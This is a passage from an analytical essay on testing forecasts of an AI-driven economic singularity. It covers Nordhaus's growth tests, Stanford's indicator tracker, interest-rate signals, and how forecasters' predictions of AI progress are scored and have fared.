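Nordhaus first applied this to consumers. Suppose an economy produces only software, which improves quickly, and handicrafts, which hardly improve. If people can't easily replace handicrafts with software, they end up spending most of their money on handicrafts, and growth slows to the handicraft rate. In a 2017 revision of the paper, Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if people could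 easily replace handicrafts with software, this wouldn't cause a singularity, because total growth would only approach the growth rate of software.

A singularity has to come from production. In the model, firms combine labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves at a constant rate. Firms use part of their output to build more of it. With an elasticity above 1, capital gradually takes over, until the economy consists of machines producing ever better machines. In the standard version with a constant elasticity *σ*, the division of income follows this rule:

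*capital income / labour income is proportional to (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)*

Effective capital is the stock of machines measured by the work they can do. In the table, capital initially earns 40 percent of income and the number of workers stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Capital's share after a thousandfold rise in effective capital | Output after a thousandfold rise | Output after a millionfold rise |
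|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 4.9 times | 7.1 times |
| 1 | 40% | 16 times | 250 times |
| 1.25 | 73% | 51 times | 16,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.8, no amount of machinery can raise output more than 7.7-fold, because the workers become the bottleneck.

Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, with machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, although workers' share of income falls towards zero. Once nearly all income goes to capital, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's law. Output therefore never becomes infinite, but Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity is only growth of 20 percent a year.

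### Six tests on US data

Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth in case the official figures were missing the change. Total factor productivity, which appears in the table, is the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain.

| Test | Expected before a singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
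| Total factor productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive |
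| Productivity outside the IT industries | Speeds up if official figures miss gains in computing | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and software were improving much faster than the figures showed, the industries that use them would have unexplained gains in productivity. He found no such gains in most of those industries.

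Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive tests. Capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The published version (Nordhaus 2021) called this conclusion tentative and presented the tests as early warning. The list of tests also seems to have changed before publication. A summary of the published paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes tests for falling capital prices and accelerating wages, and reports that the data supported neither.

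One commenter there accepted the results as some evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that they relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about technology. The assumption about elasticity matters most. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, effective capital per worker has to grow about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only ninefold if it is 5. Nordhaus saw no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, yet the date of 2100 is reliable only if it does.

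Past data may not help much in estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Albrecht writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put it well below 1, lower than Nordhaus's reading of the evidence. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI changes this. They have a point, since the estimates come from data on machines that could do only a small part of what workers do. A machine able to do a whole job would be a much closer substitute for the worker, but nobody can measure how firms respond to such machines until firms can buy them.

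In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin looks instead at spending on computing. Quiggin notes that for decades demand has grown just fast enough to offset falling prices, so IT's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If demand now grows faster than prices fall, AI could take over the economy. In late November 2026, Quiggin thought it a bit more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged.

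### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats this kind of exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 US indicators for signs of a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The lab kept three of the six indicators it attributes to Nordhaus: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital.

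It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It dropped productivity gains missing from the official accounts because those accounts, by definition, can't show them. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because, in theory, the ratio could move either way. It may rise at first, if firms build up some kinds of capital before automation raises output much, but once machines drive growth, it should come under downward pressure as each unit of capital produces more and more.

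Nordhaus predicted a rise in the ratio of capital to output because he measured capital in efficiency units, which count the work it can do. In his equations, output per ordinary unit of capital eventually rises without limit, so the ratio falls when capital is measured in ordinary units. A falling ratio is therefore poor evidence against a singularity unless economists have fully adjusted for improvements in the quality of machines.

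The lab added growth in output and in labour productivity, the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, energy consumption and electricity generation. It also added two versions of a "network-adjusted" capital share. This share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that becomes income for owners of capital anywhere along the supply chain. If it reached 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making electronics with no human labour at any stage from raw materials onwards.

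The lab rates each indicator by the same procedure:

1. Arrange the data so that a rise points towards transformation, and convert shares to a scale with no ceiling.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Allow for the fact that an unusually high or low value tends to persist for a while.
3. Simulate many artificial histories from this fit, and fit the trend again to each one, since the original estimate may be off.
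4. Simulate what each history could have produced after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
5. Compare the latest one-year average of the real data with this range of simulated values.

Results at or above the 95th percentile count as strong evidence, and those from the 80th up to the 95th count as mild evidence. Results at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory, and all others are neutral.

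These were the ratings in July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; both network-adjusted capital shares |
| Mild | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
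| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found "no decisive evidence of transformation". In May, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. Since then, only real interest rates have changed rating, from neutral to mild. The lab described them in the same words under both ratings, as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range, so they probably only just crossed the cut-off.

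In mid-November 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still reported no decisive evidence. By then it was also asking people how much money they would want to give up generative AI, which partly replaces the discarded test for unmeasured gains. The value individual users put on generative AI fell slightly between March and July.

### Can an old trend pass for new evidence?

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the 12 indicators, or two or three, should rate as mild or strong by chance. In July, six did. Six or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time if the indicators were independent, but they aren't, since several measure the same shift towards software and computing equipment.

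A bigger problem is that "nothing has changed since 2010" is the wrong comparison for an indicator that was already rising. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, with random ups and downs of about 1 point. The procedure centres its simulated range on the 2010 level, with the 95th percentile about 1.6 points higher. The share would be 1.8 points above its 2010 level by 2019 and 3.2 points above it by 2026. It would therefore count as strong evidence of an AI transformation even though its rise had not sped up, and it would have passed the cut-off three years before the release of ChatGPT.

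Both July ratings of "strong" fit this description. The lab notes that capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research each continue a historical upward trend "without signs of abatement". Nordhaus had found capital's share rising in data through 2015, but he warned that housing and mismeasurement might explain much of the increase.

The lab chose this rule because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is partly justified. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes, so a range centred on the old trend could treat the early part of a real transformation as normal. But if the share would have kept rising even without a transformation, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and people should hardly change their opinions because of the indicator. An accelerating rise would be much better evidence.

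The rule is too strict for indicators that were falling. An indicator that fell until 2019 and then rose has to climb well above its 2010 level before it counts, so the rating can miss a real change of direction. Real interest rates fell for most of the period before 2019, so their mild rating can't come from an old upward trend. That makes it more interesting than either of the strong ratings, although many things besides AI can raise interest rates. Rating every indicator against both its 2010 level and its extended trend would separate real changes from old trends that continued.

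### How late would output react?

Output and productivity are the most direct measures of an economic singularity, and neither has shown signs of one. That would be strong evidence against a singularity if these measures reacted quickly. But if an AI industry made up a thousandth of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew at 2 percent, the whole economy would grow by only about 2.1 percent in the first year.

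| Year | AI industry's share of output at the start of the year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 9 | 18% | 19.6% |

Growth stays under 3 percent for the first four years, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary good years. If output growth normally varies by about 1.5 points either way, the lab's 95th percentile would be around 4.5 percent. Growth first passes that level in year six and reaches Nordhaus's 20 percent about three years later. That warning period would be shorter if the industry's doublings were speeding up.

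The delay could also start earlier, inside the companies, because national accounts generally value the research a company does for its own use at what it cost. If an AI company made ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, measured output would not rise until the company sold something better. Self-improvement could therefore be well under way while every output indicator was neutral.

Better AI may affect the economy slowly even after it goes on sale. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm typically hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself saves the firm nothing, so productivity doesn't rise at first. It rises later because machines keep improving faster than people. In their growth model, which is based on US history, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks left to people limit overall growth.

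Much of the gain in output per worker may come only when the last worker leaves a process. In Nordhaus's example of an aeroplane, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. If most industries have not yet removed the last worker from their processes, statistics on output per worker could look ordinary until quite late.

Full automation could drastically shorten the delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what US industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it needed no human labour. Even with no other improvement in technology, output could double in about a year, or in about two years (growth of 41 percent a year) if people consumed a moderate part of it. The estimate is a maximum. It assumes that machines can already do all the work, so it doesn't help to date the stages before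 full automation.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what the statistics would look like by 2030 in three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, which would be nearly impossible to distinguish from normal variation. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. That decline of nearly 4 points a year is about eight times as fast as the shift Nordhaus measured after 2000, so it would be easy to distinguish from the earlier trend. Capital's share would still be only 55 percent, which suggests that Nordhaus's marker of 80 percent could come too late to be a useful warning.

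Figures for small groups may change before national totals do. In payroll records from 25,000 US firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 2 percent in the least exposed. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise found that real effects were concentrated in certain areas, with limited signs of a broad transformation in aggregate data. The cause of the decline among young workers is disputed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged the use of AI.

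*Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the economist Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. That may be true of free or better services whose value to users exceeds their price. But this argument can't defend a hypothesis that defines the singularity as measured growth of 20 percent a year, because such growth would have to appear in the accounts.

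### Would interest rates rise in advance?

Investors try to anticipate the future, so market prices might react years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should push rates up, because borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

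When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that period or that markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

The size of the effect on interest rates depends on how likely investors think a jump in growth is. Suppose people discount the future by 1 percent a year, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and growth is normally 2 percent. The ten-year real interest rate should then be about 3 percent. If investors see a 50 percent chance that growth will jump to 30 percent after five years, the rate rises to about 7.6 percent. If they see a 10 percent chance, it rises only to about 3.8 percent.

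In this example, a 10 percent chance of explosive growth can't add more than about 1.1 points to interest rates, even if growth becomes so fast that an extra dollar is worthless. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade also adds about 1.1 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion, but they can't show whether investors consider it impossible or give it a 10 percent chance. Because the effect is this small, heavier government borrowing could easily raise rates as much as a modest belief in a singularity would.

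Economists also disagree about whether a singularity would raise or lower real interest rates. Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that they would fall to zero as growth accelerated, although in his equations each unit of capital produces more and more, which ought to raise its return. One argument that rates would rise assumes that an extra dollar will be worth less in a richer future. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new things to buy, such as cures for diseases, people may have good reason to save for them.

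The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite answers about interest rates with different models. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth, and the race to accumulate wealth raises interest rates before transformative AI arrives. A later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between investors. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, so someone watching government bonds would conclude that no transformation was coming. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent.

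Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested how bond markets respond to news about AI. The test covered 17 releases of new models by major AI companies, according to Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). In a simple version of the theory behind the interest-rate test, such a fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, or came to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or a world without scarcity as less likely.

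Kung and Paron suspect that this is only part of the explanation. A release also moves prices only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected. If investors had expected an even better model, an impressive release could lower yields even though they still expected AI to speed up growth.

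## Can forecasts of a one-off event be tested?

Inferring investors' expectations from bond prices requires a disputed theory of saving. Forecasters state their expectations more directly, as the probability of an event by a given date. But if a forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance of happening by some date, neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong.

### What a probability for one event means

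The probability of a one-off event measures how strongly somebody believes it will happen, whereas the probability of something that happens often, such as rain, can be a frequency. A person who gives a one-off event a 20 percent chance should be equally willing to risk $1 to win $4 if it happens, or to risk $4 to win $1 if it doesn't.

No single outcome can show that the 20 percent was wrong, so researchers score forecasters over many questions. One check is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if about a fifth of the events to which they give 20 percent happen, about half of those to which they give 50 percent, and so on. Another check is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

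*Brier score = average of (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain scores 0 if they are always right and 1 if they are always wrong, while someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25.

When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe an event has a 20 percent chance, they can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by rounding down to zero, and 0.25 by hedging at 50 percent.

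The Brier score also rewards forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 20 percent every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A second forecaster says 80 percent on 20 days, 16 of which are rainy, and 5 percent on the other 80, 4 of which are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07.

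### Twenty percent against eight

A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how little one outcome can settle. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective computing power. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. For example, if a model is trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective computing power has increased fourfold.

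The exact question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective computing power would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

If the acceleration doesn't happen, the evidence favours the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1, because they gave that outcome 92 percent and the experts gave it 80. If it does happen, the evidence favours the experts by 2.5 to 1, because they gave it 20 percent and the superforecasters gave it 8. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally would then place 53 percent of their trust in the superforecasters in the first case and 71 percent in the experts in the second. If the acceleration doesn't happen, the Brier scores would be 0.04 for the experts and 0.006 for the superforecasters. If it does, they would be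 0.64 and 0.85.

Many independent questions of this kind could show whether the experts' or the superforecasters' probabilities are more accurate. With the same gap between the two groups' forecasts on each question, it would take an average of about 42 questions for the evidence to favour the experts by 20 to 1 if their probabilities were accurate, and about 54 for it to favour the superforecasters as strongly if theirs were. Nobody can ask that many independent questions about whether AI will transform its own development this decade.

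Even this question may not get a clear answer, because the study relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge how much computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new models. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't answer the question because it concerns a single company and a different measure. The medians are also fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some of the study's questions.

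### Dated predictions and the wording of surveys

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assigned a single date to each of 95 such predictions. The dates contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper found no support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

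Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. They thought one column identified the experts, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts.

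Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence placed 54 percent of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. The samples were small, but the groups seemed to differ. People who already expect general intelligence soon may be more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the first group was better informed.

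Surveys can reach researchers who would never publish a prediction, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and that forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116.

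An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so nobody had to reconcile the two. The answers are evidence that researchers disagree with both the most confident sceptics and the most confident enthusiasts, but they are a poor basis for predicting a date, because the wording of the question can move it by 69 years.

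The dates have also moved in both directions. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the 50 percent date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 in a 2016 survey to 2076 in a 2019 survey. It was 2060 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey and fell to 2047 the next year. AI Impacts notes that individual predictions are spread over about a century, so many must be wrong, although the overall distribution could still be informative.

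### How forecasts made since 2022 have fared

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts gave probabilities on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had been resolved. Participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

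| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 only if they were independent.

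The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Experts on climate technology had expected $3.50, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do. That would make them more accurate than outsiders when progress is faster than both groups expect, as in AI, and less accurate when it is slower, as in climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

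Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

Forecasters did better in AI Digest's survey about AI in 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. Most of the 421 participants found it through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. The group was therefore far more optimistic about AI's capabilities than most people.

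| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
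| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, except for one large underestimate in cybersecurity. But the participants underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made much more specific predictions in *AI 2027*. Their scenario describes AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In early 2026, the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

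The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. It conceded that one of them, about how companies train AI to follow written principles, had been easy because it was already true when the scenario was published.

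*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside review from April 2026, counted 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed and 13 as ahead or on track. Another 13 were "emerging", 9 couldn't yet be tested, and 4 were behind. A critic can therefore report that only about a quarter of the predictions had come true, while a supporter can report that only four were behind.

By November, the same forecasters had made the opposite mistake. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. Their model may be wrong, but METR's estimate is also uncertain.

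Some forecasters grade their own predictions without having given probabilities for them. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That 48 percent hit rate would be about right for a forecaster who gave each prediction an even chance, but very poor for one who was 90 percent sure of each.

### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

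The resolved questions concern test scores, prices and revenue, but the disputed event would be a break with everything that came before. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Likewise, in the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

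Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Someone who expects transformative AI in thirty years may think progress will be slow, or may think scores will rise fast on benchmarks that leave out most of what matters. Short-run questions test only the opinion that progress will be slow.

The success of the "no change" rule shows a more basic problem with judging forecasters by past accuracy. The rule scored well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Likewise, a rule that always predicts no singularity will have a perfect Brier score of 0 until one occurs. Over twenty uneventful years, a forecaster who gives each year a 5 percent chance scores 0.0025. If the event comes in the twenty-first year, the forecaster's average rises to about 0.045 and the rule's to about 0.048. The forecaster finishes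 slightly ahead, but anyone who chose whom to trust by past accuracy would have chosen the rule up to that point.

Short-run records still have some value. A forecaster who is overconfident about test scores is probably overconfident about singularities too, and a modest correlation could easily go undetected in 38 questions, only a few of them about AI. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts put the probability at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The question is easy to resolve because it is about one person's stated opinion, but he may be mistaken.

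### Questions that may never resolve

Forecasters can replace a distant event with a near-term indicator, a measurable outcome that should change their minds about the event. Rival camps should disagree about what the indicator will show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expect the largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts in 2030, and superforecasters expect 86. The difference is not statistically significant, so the eventual figure will do little to show which group understands AI better.

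Indicators can also test each part of a forecast separately, long before the predicted event. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive used estimates of spending, the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's retrospective, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds the first two estimates fairly accurate. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and they actually improved by about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a fourfold gain, while the actual rate gives a 240-fold gain.

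An indicator can become meaningless before anyone uses it. The survey about 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category, so the question had no answer. An indicator can also diverge from what it is meant to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example from a forecaster's own predictions. He had expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's collection, but the real figure seemed to be about twenty times. Anyone judging AI by such tasks alone would greatly overestimate its ability at ordinary work.

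A conditional forecast is an estimate of how probable an event would be if something else happened first. In the 2025 pilot study, participants supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration then rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20 to 20.5. METR concludes that observing such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Both groups thought they would learn little from seeing AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

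Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a superforecaster gives the month-long projects a 25 percent chance of being solved in time, and puts the chance of the acceleration at 18 percent if they are solved and 8 percent overall. The cases where the projects are solved contribute a quarter of 18, or 4.5 points, to the overall 8 percent. The other 3.5 points have to come from the remaining three-quarters of cases, so the superforecaster must give the acceleration a chance of just under 5 percent if the projects remain unsolved. If the deadline passes with the projects unsolved and the forecast is still 8 percent, then whatever happens to AI afterwards, the superforecaster has failed to update as the earlier forecasts implied.

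Researchers have used the method with a real experiment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants stated in advance how the results of a trial of AI help for laboratory novices would change their estimates of biological risk. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together. This doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, and people who read each other's numbers may converge for social reasons.

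Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, and meeting the condition may also leave the final question open. When participants in the pilot study supposed that AI progress had accelerated threefold, or even tenfold, they still disagreed about whether catastrophes or extreme changes in energy use would follow. Before they made that supposition, the experts' median forecasts for such events were all above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent.

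A more radical solution is to score people on how well they predict other people's answers. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called reciprocal scoring. Each member of one group gets a better score the closer they come to the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the other group to be working hard to find the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. Researchers can then pay people for careful forecasts about the year 2100 without waiting to see what happens.

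But the method also rewards conventional wisdom. A forecaster who has good reasons to put an event at 40 percent, and knows that the other group will say 5 percent, scores better by answering 5 percent. When an event is unprecedented, the unusual views may be the ones worth considering.

Readers can also misunderstand the answers. A panellist who expects 30 percent of colleagues to call progress "rapid" in 2030 may be certain that those colleagues will be wrong, so the 30 percent is not the panellist's probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after an error over a question about other people's answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, which describes a long-running panel of AI experts.

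Forecasts can be tested without an outcome by looking at how forecasters revise them. Well-calibrated forecasters can't predict which way they will revise a forecast, because if they could, they should revise it now. The size of their revisions should also be limited. If a forecast starts at probability *p*, the squares of all its later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, that average is 0.25. Each move from 40 to 60 percent or back adds 0.04, so seven of them exceed it. Exceeding the average once may be bad luck, but forecasters who do it habitually are reacting to noise.

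Forecasts of AI have recently moved mostly toward earlier dates and greater impact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had moved toward later dates in 2025, so its record doesn't show a constant bias. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, suspects that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's November assessment should have done so months earlier, on evidence they already had.

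### Current claims with a deadline

Several prominent forecasts can be checked by the end of 2028. The table lists the outcome that would count against each one, though only weakly if the forecast was near 50 percent.

| Forecast | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark: AI that can build a better version of itself, completely autonomously, by the end of 2028 | 60% or more | No such system exists on 31 December 2028 |
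| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | 2027 ends with neither |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% | People are still better at some of it at the end of 2027, for those above 50%; its arrival, for those below |
| Mowshowitz: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | One arrives in 2027 |

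Lifland and colleagues use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company is likely to face this choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from how companies use their staff. The slowdown condition also needs a definition before 2027 ends. Otherwise, a company could pause for a few weeks, and both sides could claim that the forecast had been right or void.

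Clark's forecast is clearer but comes in two versions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* first describes it as an AI model "fully training its successor", then quotes Clark describing a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself. If an AI trained a successor that was no better, only the first version would come true. Someone scoring the forecast would also have to decide whether the system still counts if people choose its chips and budget. Clark's wording is about what the system can do, so the forecast would be correct even if a company had such a system but never let it run, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

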